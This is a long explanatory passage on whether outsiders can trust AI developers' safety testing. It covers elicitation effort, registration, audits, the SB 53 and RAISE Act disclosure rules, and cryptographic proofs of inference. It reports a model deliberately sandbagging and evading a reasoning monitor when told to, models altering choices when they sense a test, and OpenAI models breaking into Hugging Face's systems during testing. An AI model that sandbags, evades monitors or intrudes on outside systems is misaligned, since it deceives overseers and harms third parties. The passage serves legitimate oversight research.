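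A low score means little unless outsiders know how much effort the testers made. Barnett and Thiergart go further and argue that testing can't establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because there is no principled way to tell whether the testers have drawn out its full ability. They allow a partial exception when the worry is misuse by people, since testers then only have to find more than an attacker would. They thought this possible in principle, but extremely unlikely for the tests developers were running in 2024. An outsider could check whether testers had managed it for a particular model only by comparing their time, tools and access with an attacker's.

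Test results also depend on whether the model sandbags, meaning that it deliberately does badly. When OpenAI told Astra to sandbag on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 85% to 69%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of its deliberate wrong answers. The same monitor had flagged nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably detect secret sandbagging by Astra.

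Astra was following instructions in this experiment, so the result isn't evidence that it sandbags without being told to. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside the company found no sandbagging. But models do notice tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the Mythos 5.2 card, which reports that 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's automated behaviour tests showed signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how this changes the model's behaviour, so readers don't know which way to correct the results.

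A developer's silence about its testing is the hardest thing for outsiders to interpret. In the theory, the main innocent explanation is that a test gave no result, but AI developers have several others. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a safety report, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics saw this as a breach of the company's public promises. The version of the report that Reed and colleagues assessed came out on June 27, so the silence was at least partly delay. Anthropic says it may skip its most laborious studies for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results probably wouldn't change its assessment. Other developers may be protecting sensitive details.

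Because an omission can have many innocent explanations, outsiders can't assume the worst about every one, which can benefit a developer with something to hide. Developers could narrow the explanations by saying why something is missing. "We didn't run this test" and "we ran it but can't publish the result" are both more informative than a blank. In 2025 Meta said that it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers. It didn't publish the results, but outsiders at least knew that there were results to ask for.

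### Where the theory fits badly

In the effort example, outsiders know that one model in five is dangerous and that a thorough test catches 90% of the dangers. Nobody has such figures for AI. Medicine regulators can look back on thousands of trials, but each leading developer has released only a modest number of frontier models, and each model is more capable than the last. The percentages above show the direction and rough strength of the evidence, but they aren't estimates for any real model.

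Unlike the firm in the example, a real developer may not know how rigorous its own test was. Its testers may work for weeks and still miss the prompt that would have worked. The developer can therefore publish a clean report in good faith even when the risk is 14.9%, and a penalty for deliberate carelessness would not prevent this.

The one-off example leaves out reputation, which can also give a developer reason to test thoroughly. The firm in that example tested thoroughly only if it had to pay more than about 18.3 whenever an approved model turned out to be dangerous. A trusted firm that tests thoroughly earns 7.2 per model on average, so losing the profits from its next three models would cost it about 21.6. If every missed danger came to light and cost the firm that much, it would test thoroughly without any liability. If only half came to light, it would have to lose the profits from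 six models each time. Losses this large are plausible for a company that expects to release models for years. But reputation protects the public only if someone eventually discovers what the developer missed and can tell that the developer was careless, not just unlucky.

The biggest mismatch is that often no regulator has to approve the model before release. Some laws require developers to report on their testing, but developers mostly decide for themselves when to release. Outside testers also depend on developers' goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". Governments sometimes step in. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models was suspended on June 12, 2026, after the US government issued an export-control directive. But the suspension came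 after the models' release, and it wasn't a decision about whether their test results were good enough.

Even where nobody has to approve a model, a developer's own safety policy can tempt it to test less thoroughly, as a regulator can, because a finding of danger commits it to expensive safeguards. After OpenAI found that Astra might reach the Critical level, it took steps that a weaker test would have let it avoid: it encrypted the model, restricted its use inside the company and paused work that didn't meet the new rules.

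A developer can remove the temptation to test weakly by adopting safeguards without waiting for proof that they are needed. Anthropic does this for its first biology threshold, applying the protections even though it isn't certain that Mythos 5.1 can significantly help someone with basic training produce a known weapon. A clean result would then gain Anthropic nothing unless it dropped the safeguards in response, so outsiders have less reason to worry about how hard it looked. They still have reason to worry about the next threshold, where the developer relies on not finding the dangerous capability. That is the threshold for replacing rare experts at Anthropic, and the Critical level at OpenAI, which treats Astra as "High" in biology.

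Finally, the theory treats testing as harmless, which isn't always true of AI. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's safety testing. Thorough elicitation gives a model tools, time and encouragement to act as dangerously as it can, so more rigorous tests can be riskier. Some of the danger also arises before outsiders have any report to read. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, argued after the break-in that release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could already do harm during training or in the developer's own tests.

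## What registration, logs and random audits make visible

AI developers' reports mostly leave outsiders unsure how much effort went into testing, but a firm can also hide its results, the number of tests it ran and their design. Regulators in other fields have long had ways to uncover each of these, though every method leaves something hidden.

| Instrument | What outsiders can see with it | What stays hidden |
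|---|---|---|
| Registration before the test | The design of the registered test | Tests the firm didn't register, and effort |
| Duty to publish results | The results of the tests that the duty covers | The results of other tests, and effort |
| Complete log | How many tests the firm ran and what each one found | How hard the testers worked on each test |
| Random audit | Effort in the tests that the auditor picks | Effort that left no record |
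| Published pass rate | How often products pass | Which products passed, and why |
| Buyers' own checks | Whether the product is good | How the firm tested it |

### Registering a test in advance

A firm registers a test by filing the design with an outside body before the test starts. Registration stops the firm from moving the pass mark after seeing the result, but the firm can still find out in private which design to register.

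Suppose a third of unsafe cars fail only in side collisions, a third only in head-on collisions and a third in both, while safe cars pass every test. Either crash test alone passes one third of the unsafe cars. If half of all cars are safe, a car that passes has a 75% chance of being safe, just enough for the regulator in the approval example. Now suppose each firm first crashes a few cars in private and then registers whichever test its car will pass. Of 600 car models, half of them safe, all 300 safe models and 200 of the 300 unsafe ones pass, so a car that passes has only a 60% chance of being safe. Yet each firm that passed registered one test, ran it as described and published the true result. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the test itself.

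Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, warns that registration works only if unregistered trials are expensive. Felgenhauer's main concern, though, is that registration can lead people to fake results.

In the model, a researcher wants to publish a claim that has a 50% chance of being true. Publication is worth 1 to the researcher if the claim is true and 0.7 if it is false, because the researcher somewhat dislikes being wrong. An experiment gives the right answer 80% of the time and lowers the researcher's payoff by 0.15. Faking a positive result lowers it by 0.75, which can include the risk of punishment. The journal publishes any positive result.

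Without registration, the researcher keeps experimenting until one result is positive or four are negative. After the first negative result, the claim has only a 20% chance of being true. Faking would then bring in 0.76 on average at a cost of 0.75, but another experiment has a much higher expected net payoff. After a second negative result, the claim is so doubtful that faking would bring in only 0.72, less than it costs, so the researcher never fakes. Out of 1,000 claims, the journal publishes 499 true ones and 295 false ones.

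With registration, the researcher can run only one experiment and must either report the real result or fake one. After a negative result, faking still leaves the researcher 0.01 better off and no other option is better, so the researcher fakes. The journal publishes all 1,000 claims and learns nothing. Registration would work as intended if the payoff deduction for faking were 0.8. The researcher would then accept the negative result, and the journal would publish 400 true claims and 100 false ones.

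Felgenhauer proves that requiring registration never reduces faking in this model, because any researcher who would fake without it would also fake with it. But the model's journal is unusually trusting. A drug regulator that expected fakes would no longer approve products based on one positive result.

### Logging every test

A register that contains every test and its result is a complete log. With such a log, the regulator in the approval example would no longer have to allow for secret repeats, so firms could go back to the test that passes a third of unsafe products. If firms can run two tests on average, a log would raise the approval rate of firms limited to one test from 60% to 67% and lower the rate of the other firms from 73% to 67%.

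The regulator's average payoff in that case is zero with or without the log. If each test cost 0.1, the log would make the regulator worse off, because without the log its suspicion of repeated tests forces firms to use a much better test.

A laboratory or online platform can keep a complete log of a firm's tests only if the firm can't test anywhere else. A firm that keeps its own log can leave tests out. Even from a complete log, outsiders can learn little about how much effort went into the tests.

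### How well trial registers work

Registers of drug trials come closest to such a log, but companies and universities often ignore the reporting rules. American law requires the sponsors of many trials to post results on a public register within a year of collecting the last of the main data. Dai and colleagues cite a count from *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, by DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre. Of the 4,209 trials identifiable as due by September 2019, sponsors had reported 1,722 (40.9%) on time and 2,686 in total, on time or late, leaving 1,523 with no results.

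Much of this failure to report may be neglect. After adjusting for other differences, DeVito and colleagues found that companies had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-commercial sponsors. The US government's own trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. But overdue company trials were more likely than other overdue trials to stay unreported. Companies that report routinely but hold back bad news would produce this pattern, although other causes would too.

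The register at least lets outsiders count what is missing. Without it, they could not have known about most of those 1,523 trials. But they can't always tell whether the law covers a trial, because the register withholds some of the relevant information as commercially confidential.

The newest American figure is for missing results rather than late ones. FDA (2026), a news release from the US Food and Drug Administration, reported that 29.6% of the studies very likely to be covered had no results on the register. The share in 2019 was 36.2%, which suggests some improvement, but the two counts define covered trials differently.

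The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day, but it rarely does. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. The enforcement list on the FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page, which goes back to 2021, shows eight sponsors that received a formal notice and no fines. Russo (2026) reported in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* that two more companies received letters in October. If all eight sponsors on the list had paid $10,000 a day for a year, the total would have been less than $10,000 for each of the 3,000 trials.

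Europe's newer register has similar problems. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials due to report results there. Sponsors reported 116 on time and 20 late, and published no substantive results for the other 98. The researchers also found 47 supposed results documents that left out data on some of the main outcomes, the number of participants, or both. Bruckner concludes that regulators never checked the files' contents.

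The European Medicines Regulatory Network, which brings together Europe's drug regulators, has promised to include the number of trials with summaries of results in its quarterly reports by the end of 2026. That number will expose entries with no summary, but someone will still have to read the documents to find the worthless ones.

### How often someone has to look

Someone also has to look inside a test to judge the effort that went into it. In the effort example, a firm that the regulator trusts gains 2.2 by secretly switching from the thorough test to the weak one. Suppose an auditor picks tests at random and the firm pays a penalty of 20 if an audited test was weak. The expected penalty for a weak test is 20 times the chance of an audit, so the firm has no reason to weaken its test if that chance is at least 11%.

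Real auditors make mistakes. If the auditor catches only 80% of weak tests and wrongly flags 5% of thorough ones, switching to the weak test raises the chance of a penalty after an audit by 75 percentage points instead of 100. The auditor must then examine about 15% of tests. At that rate, the firm earns 7.05 with the thorough test and 7.00 with the weak one. False alarms reduce a careful firm's average earnings by 0.15.

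A smaller penalty requires more audits. If the firm can pay only 5, the auditor has to examine 44% of tests, or 59% with the same errors. A regulator could do without fines by auditing before it decides and refusing approval to any firm the auditor flags. It would then have to audit 23% of tests, or 31% with the errors.

Fines for weak testing can rule out an outcome that liability for harm left open, in which the regulator refuses every model and firms therefore don't test properly. With random audits and a penalty of 20, a firm that submits a report does better with the thorough test even if it expects a refusal, because that test costs 1 and the weak one costs 2.2 in expected penalties. The regulator can work this out, so it has no reason to refuse a clean report. Refusing approval to flagged firms doesn't rule out that outcome, since a firm that expects a refusal anyway has nothing to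 lose from being flagged.

Whether an audit deters weak testing depends on what the auditor looks at. Suppose the auditor runs a new thorough test on every approved model, and the firm pays a penalty of 20 each time this finds a danger that the firm missed. Out of every 100 models, the firm would be penalized for about 12.6 if it used the weak test and 1.8 if it used the thorough one. Even with every approved model retested, switching to the weak test would add only 2.16 per model to the firm's expected penalty, slightly less than the 2.2 it gains. The added penalty is this small because most models are harmless, so most weak tests miss nothing.

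An auditor who wants to judge effort needs records of the testing itself, such as the prompts the testers tried, the attempts they allowed and the hours they worked. These records exist only if the firm keeps them, and a careless firm could pad them with thousands of pointless prompts.

Audits also have to continue when they seem useless. If they work, every firm tests thoroughly and the auditor finds only false alarms. A regulator that then cut audits to save money would give firms a reason to weaken their tests again, so it needs to fix the audit rate in advance. With either auditor, a firm could pay for its own audits and still make a profit even if each one cost 40 times as much as the thorough test.

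### Counting how often products pass

Sometimes outsiders can't examine any single test but can count the results. Many universities publish the share of students who get each grade, and anyone can see how a rating agency's scores are distributed. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study how much this reveals. In their model, the firm announces a test, and outsiders see only how often each result occurs. The firm can secretly change which products get which result, as long as the totals stay the same.

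In the approval example, the firm's best test passes 400 products out of 600. Outsiders would notice if it passed more. It could keep the total at 400 while passing more unsafe products and fewer safe ones, but it would gain nothing, because it earns the same from any approval. Lin and Liu prove that a firm that doesn't care about the state can always get its full-commitment payoff this way, so a published pass rate can replace a public test.

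This depends on the firm staying honest when it has nothing to gain either way. If the test cost anything, the firm could skip it and pass 400 products at random. A pass would then be uninformative, although the pass rate would look right. Liability for unsafe products would prevent this if it outweighed the cost of testing, because the firm would want its 400 passes to go to safe products first.

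Some firms would rather keep their best products. In one of Lin and Liu's examples, a dealer has 100 used cars, 30 of them good, and buyers want a car only if it is at least 50% likely to be good. Every sale is worth 2 to the dealer, an unsold good car is worth 1 and an unsold bad car is worth nothing. The dealer's best public test passes all 30 good cars and 30 of the bad ones.

If buyers see only that 60 cars passed, the dealer can fail the good cars and pass 60 bad ones. It still sells 60 cars and keeps the 30 good ones, which raises its payoff from 120 to 150. Buyers expect this and buy nothing. No other test would help the dealer, because whenever buyers accept one result and refuse another, the dealer gains by selling bad cars in place of good ones.

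A school with the same proportions of strong and weak students has no such problem. It gets 2 from placing a strong student in a job and 1 from placing a weak one, so passing a weak student in place of a strong one would leave it worse off. Employers can therefore trust its grades even if they know only how many students passed. In general, when outsiders can only accept or reject, knowing the pass rate is enough if the firm gains at least as much when a good product is accepted as when a bad one is.

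The totals also take a long time to become reliable. In the effort example, 82% of models get a clean report after the thorough test and 94% after the weak one. Outsiders need results from roughly 70 models to tell the two tests apart with a 5% chance of error either way. With 70, they could call the testing weak if the firm reported danger in seven or fewer. They would then wrongly accuse about 5% of firms that tested thoroughly and miss about 6% of those that tested weakly.

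A shorter record still provides some evidence. If outsiders initially think the two tests equally likely, ten clean reports in a row lower the probability that the firm tests thoroughly from 50% to 20%. But this assumes they know how many models are dangerous. If only one in 15 of a firm's models were dangerous instead of one in five, thorough testing would produce clean reports 94% of the time, just as careless testing does when one in five is dangerous. Outsiders then couldn't distinguish a careful firm with safer models from a careless firm with ordinary ones, however many reports they saw.

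### When buyers can check for themselves

Outsiders could also ignore the firm's testing and check the product directly. However, Lukyanov and Safaryan (2026) show in *Persuasion under the Threat of Verification* that cheaper checks can make the firm disclose less and leave everyone worse off.

In their model, buyers see the result of the firm's public test and can then pay to learn for certain whether the product is good. Buyers' costs of checking are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. A more informative public test costs the firm more.

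The table applies their formulas to 1,000 products with one buyer each. One product in five is good, and a buyer accepts a product that is at least 50% likely to be good. A buyer loses 1 from a wrong decision, and the firm gains 1 from each acceptance. The public test in the middle column costs the firm 0.15 per product.

| | Checks cost up to 1 | Checks cost up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm's public test | Passes all 200 good products and 200 bad ones | None |
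| Buyers who check | 200 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 120 |
| Buyers' average loss, including the cost of checks | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Firm's average payoff | 0.15 | 0.08 |

When checks become cheaper, twice as many buyers check, but they make more mistakes because the firm has stopped testing. If the firm had kept testing, all 400 buyers whose product passed would have checked it and accepted only the 200 good ones. The firm's payoff would have been 0.05 after paying for the test, compared with 0.08 at no cost without a test, because some buyers check anyway and find 80 good products. Buyers would have preferred the firm to keep testing, since they would have made no mistakes and lost only 0.10 on average.

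The result depends on the firm's test being expensive. If it were free, the same fall in the cost of checks would lead the firm to use a stricter test, and the probability that a passing product is good would rise from 50% to 71%. The firm would do this because buyers who checked would then be less likely to discover a bad product.

The kind of check matters too. Lukyanov and Safaryan contrast their model with one by Matysková and Montes (2023), in which the firm informs buyers for free and a buyer chooses how much more evidence to pay for. In that model, cheaper evidence never hurts the buyer when there are only two states and the buyer can only accept or reject.

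Buyers may also share what they find. A buyer who might hear about someone else's check has less reason to pay for their own, so wider sharing reduces checking. But Lukyanov and Safaryan find cases in which wider sharing makes the firm's public test more informative, even though cheaper checks would make it less informative.

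## Laws, outside auditors and technical proofs for AI testing

California and New York have passed laws that require AI developers to publish some information about their safety tests, but neither law creates a register of tests like the one for drug trials. Outside auditors and technical proofs could partly make up for the lack of a register. Auditors can read records that the public never sees, and a proof can show that a particular model gave the answers its developer reported.

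### What developers must tell the public

California's law, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws cover models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and exclude models trained with less, however capable they are. Both put their main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

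SB 53 and the RAISE Act use nearly the same words about testing. Under both, a large developer must publish a framework that explains how the developer sets its danger thresholds and uses outside evaluators. It must also publish a report with each new model, which can be a system card. The table follows the text of SB 53 in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), and the text of the RAISE Act from the New York State Senate.

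| Information | Who sees it |
|---|---|
| Summary of the developer's tests for catastrophic risk, and their results | The public |
| How far outside evaluators took part | The public |
| Details that the developer removes as trade secrets or security risks | Only the developer, which must keep them for five years |
| Summary of the risks from using models inside the company | A state office |
| Elicitation, number of attempts, abandoned runs | Neither law requires the developer to tell anyone |

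So the public learns some results and a little about the tests' design, but not how hard the testers looked for problems. The duty to report covers only assessments under the developer's own framework, so a developer can leave out an informal test that went badly. Both laws also hold large developers to their frameworks, which gives those developers a reason to promise little.

Both laws forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. This gives outsiders some reason to believe a specific claim, since a developer that reported 400 hours of testing after doing only 40 would probably be breaking the law. But "we found no dangerous capability" can be true even after one afternoon of weak testing.

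The penalties are small compared with the gains from a release. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Suppose a release is worth $100 million to the developer. In the effort example, approval was worth 10 and a trusted firm gained 2.2 by secretly using the weak test. At the same ratio, this developer would gain $22 million, so even a $3 million fine it was certain to pay wouldn't deter it.

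The fine is also far from certain. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that California has no systematic way to check compliance and will have to rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

An analysis of SB 53 by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes a draft that required annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing profession time to grow. The RAISE Act as first introduced also required outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Legislators dropped both requirements before the laws were final.

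### What developers tell only a regulator

A public report has to leave out details that would help attackers or rivals. A regulator can receive more detail in confidence, but California and New York make little use of this option. Under their laws, developers confidentially send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, usually every three months, but don't have to send a fuller version of their public reports. An investigator could later compare a published report with the unredacted copy, but wouldn't find a test that the developer had left out of both.

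The European Union relies more on confidential reports. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers to disclose similar information directly to regulators. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that offers developers of general-purpose models one way to comply. Developers that signed the safety chapter of that version agreed to send the EU's AI Office a report on each of their most powerful models, to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as a realistic attacker could, and in most cases to bring in independent evaluators.

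A confidential report can show a regulator how a test was designed and some of the effort behind it, and the regulator can ask follow-up questions. In the effort example, that would be enough, because the regulator also decides whether to approve the model. With real AI models, the people deciding whether to trust a release are often customers, investors or legislators. The report helps them only if the regulator acts on it or publishes a conclusion.

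### Why a fuller report doesn't prove effort

Legislators who wanted more detail could adopt STREAM, an existing standard that Reed and colleagues used to score three developers' reports. Under STREAM, a report should state which threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded it, which version of the model they tested and how they elicited its abilities. The report should also include a sample question, human scores for comparison and the result that would have changed the developer's conclusion.

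*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template that covers any kind of AI evaluation and includes more detail about the people who carry it out. Evaluators explain who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, who chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. The resources include time, money and computing power, which come closest to measuring effort. Evaluators must also justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings.

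Staufer and colleagues used this template to score 20 reports from 2023 to 2025. Each item got 0 if the report left it out, 1 for a minimal account and 2 for a full one. The average was 1.25 for what the evaluators tested and 1.15 for how they tested it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for who chose and paid the evaluators. Thirteen of the 20 reports had nothing about access and resources.

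These scores measure disclosure, not the quality of the testing. For example, a report would get full marks for review if it said that nobody had reviewed the work and explained why.

Even a perfect score would not solve the problem in the effort example. A firm that ran the weak test could copy a description of the thorough one. It could also truthfully report that it tried 500 prompts, even if an expert would have chosen none of them. A detailed report makes a lie easier to expose, but only if someone later sees the records.

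*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes putting the burden of proof on the developer. The developer would have to list the assumptions behind its conclusion, including that its elicitation was adequate, and defend them to outside experts. If the experts weren't convinced, the developer would have to stop. The regulator in the effort example responds in the same way when it refuses a clean report of unknown rigour.

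A developer might be able to meet this demand when the risk is people misusing the model. For example, it could show that its testers were able to fine-tune a version that had no safety training, while the public gets only monitored access. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to meet the demand when the risk is harm the model might cause by itself, so their rule could stop a developer that had tested as thoroughly as anyone knows how.

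Some of the missing detail would help attackers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's industry department (ISED), suggests giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. The public might learn how evaluators built and checked a set of dangerous questions, and perhaps see some invented examples, without seeing the questions themselves. This answers most of the objection about hazardous detail, but the public must rely on the trusted bodies to judge whether the hidden part was good.

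### How much an outside auditor can check

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits that check developers' claims against confidential records. They define four levels of assurance.

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can find | What the auditor can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off | Dangers that standard tests reveal | Abilities that need skilled elicitation; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
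| 2 | Months; partial access to the model's internals, samples of test logs, staff interviews | Careless testing; cherry-picked results | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Years; full access to models, records and staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
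| 4 | Continuous; hardware checks and surprise inspections as well | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

A level 1 audit exposes some results that the developer might have missed or withheld. But it can miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, so it resembles the weak rerun in the effort example, which left a 10.9% risk if the developer's own test was also weak. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests and reads samples of its logs, so it starts to see how much effort the developer made. This works like a random audit as long as the auditor, rather than the developer, picks the sample. The public still sees only the auditor's conclusion.

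Auditors can also draw firmer conclusions from missing information than readers of a system card can. A gap in a system card has many innocent explanations, but an auditor who asks for a particular log and is refused can rule out most of them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to assume the worst if a company refuses access without a good reason.

In January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and public products, though a few recent ones had reached level 1. In their proposal, published that month, Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected level 2 to be practical by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might become possible in early and late 2027, respectively, if investment began soon.

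Developers may object that audits would expose their trade secrets. Companies already solve a similar problem in mergers, where a separate team reads a rival's confidential files but takes no part in decisions the information could affect. AI auditors could work on the developer's premises, divide sensitive material among themselves and face legal penalties for leaks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that information might still spread between developers that share an auditor.

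Cost is a weaker objection for large developers. A $1 million audit is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold in the state laws. Brundage and colleagues call their estimates very uncertain, but an audit costing five times as much would still be 1% of that revenue. Qualified auditors are harder to find than the money, and many of them own shares in the companies they would be auditing.

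An audit can also go out of date within days if the developer changes the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to specify the model version and safeguards it covers, and to expire when either changes.

### Who pays the auditor

If the developer chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to be lenient even when the fee doesn't depend on the result, because it may want to be hired again. Leniency can raise the cost of auditing, because an auditor who catches fewer weak tests has to examine more tests overall. In the effort example with a penalty of 20, an auditor who caught 80% of weak tests had to examine about 15% of all tests, while one who caught only 40% would have to examine 31%.

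Other industries treat an auditor's independence as doubtful if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. An auditor with clients of equal size would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and there are few frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from a company they audit. They say that at level 3, the auditor's pay must come from someone other than the company. They called for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors.

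The RAISE Act contains one possible model. Large developers have to share the costs of the state office that administers the law but can't choose a different office if they dislike its decisions. A legislature could fund auditors in the same way. *Frontier AI Auditing* has some authors who work for organizations that assess AI models and may benefit from greater demand for audits, but this proposal would reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit.

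### Keeping the questions secret

A developer that knows an auditor's questions can train its model on them, deliberately or by accident. The ISED post therefore recommends withholding a large share of each question set and leaving it with an impartial third party. This protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to see what it measures.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the effects of such secrecy. Six developers competed for 51 groups of customers over 40 monthly rounds, as 13 benchmarks gradually came into use. Each model had six abilities, such as coding and safety, which each benchmark weighted differently. Language models made the developers' decisions in some runs, and fixed rules did in others.

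Dave and colleagues measured the gap between a model's benchmark score and the satisfaction of the customers whose needs were closest to what the benchmark measured. In the runs with language models, making every benchmark private narrowed this gap on 10 of the 13 benchmarks and widened it on three. In the rule-based runs, it narrowed the gap on nine and widened it on four.

The gap could widen because the private questions measured a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a medical test is meant to be 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning. A model that scores 60 for knowledge and 80 for reasoning should get 67 overall. If the private questions are half knowledge and half reasoning, it gets 70, although it is no better at medicine. In a test for dangerous abilities, a similar shift toward a model's weak points would make the model look safer than it is.

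This pattern disappeared when Dave and colleagues gave the private questions exactly the same mix as the public ones. The result depends heavily on their assumptions, since they chose the benchmarks' weights, the customers' needs and how far the private questions differed from the public ones. Their simulation also leaves out developers' internal safety tests, and they present the result as a hypothesis to test, not a forecast. But it suggests that someone independent should check what a secret test measures.

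### Proving that a test ran

Secure hardware can protect both the developer's model and the auditor's questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The developer submits its encrypted model, and the auditor submits the questions and marking code. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement containing the result and a digital fingerprint of the model, the questions and the code. The statement then goes into a public log.

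Anyone can then check which model took which test and what it scored. Customers can also check that they are using the tested model, if it runs on similar hardware. This would expose a developer that tested one version and released another.

Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a version of Llama 3.1 that has 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the $0.12 it cost on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU). Most of the difference arose because their secure hardware had no GPU. The same work on similar processors without the secure environment cost $2.61. They expect a system with secure GPUs to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary use.

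Their hardware also had too little memory for the full model, so they tested a compressed version. It answered 51.4% of questions correctly on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model in a setup that could also read longer texts. In a test for dangerous abilities, a drop like this would make the model look safer. Outsiders also have to trust the company that makes the hardware, and researchers have found attacks on such systems. Repeating the test on several companies' hardware would make the result more trustworthy, but a flaw in any one company's hardware could then leak the model or the questions.

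Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in the hardware. The developer publishes a short code that commits it to one exact model. It can then prove mathematically that this model gave a particular answer to a particular prompt, and anyone can check the proof without having the model. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) says that such proofs would let users confirm which model had answered them, and could help verify compliance with limits on the pace of AI development.

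Until recently, these proofs were too slow for large models. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds on one GPU. This took 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and cost 6.4 cents. If each question and its answer together came to 4,096 tokens, proving a model's answers to all 322 questions of the virology test would cost about $21 and take a little over eight hours at that rate.

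Sable isn't suitable for secret models, because each proof reveals a little about the model. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the whole model. Anthropic's FlashProve keeps the model secret and works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters. Pogorelec (2026) reported that its overhead is 70 to 95 times in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. According to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a different way of checking a model's answers, FlashProve takes 58.8 seconds to prove one token after a 1,024-token prompt, and checking the proof takes about 21 seconds.

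According to Solberg, a proof from the rival system FlashProve normally covers only one token. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but checks them less strictly. If someone cuts a reply short, the proof still works for the shorter reply, so a developer in a safety test could stop the model just before the dangerous part of its answer. Sable's proofs cover the whole reply, including the point where the model stopped.

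Both systems also have to replace the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic that gives the same result every time. With Sable, the altered version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original 86.3% of the time. Altered versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on two standard tests. A safety test of the altered version is therefore quite informative about the original, but the proof applies only to the altered version.

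### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof that a test ran doesn't show whether the test was demanding. In the effort example, the firm already had to report its result truthfully, so a proof of that result would add nothing. A clean result on the weak test would still mean a 14.9% risk. A proof also can't rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

A proof also doesn't show that there were no other runs. Suppose an auditor has approved a thorough test that catches a dangerous model 90% of the time, independently on each attempt. The firm repeats the test in private until it gets a clean run, then publishes a proof of that run only. If it can try ten times, a dangerous model has a 65% chance of at least one clean run. Out of 100 models, 20 of them dangerous, all 80 harmless models and about 13 dangerous ones end up with a valid proof, so a model with a proof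 has a 14% chance of being dangerous. This risk exceeds the regulator's limit of 10% once the firm can make six attempts.

An auditor can make this kind of selection harder. A model's answers usually depend partly on chance, but Sable's proofs include the random seed that determines them, and the developer doesn't choose that seed. If the auditor also fixes the model and the prompts in advance, repeating the test gives the same answers. With secure hardware, the auditor can keep the questions sealed and allow only one run, so the firm can't practice on them.

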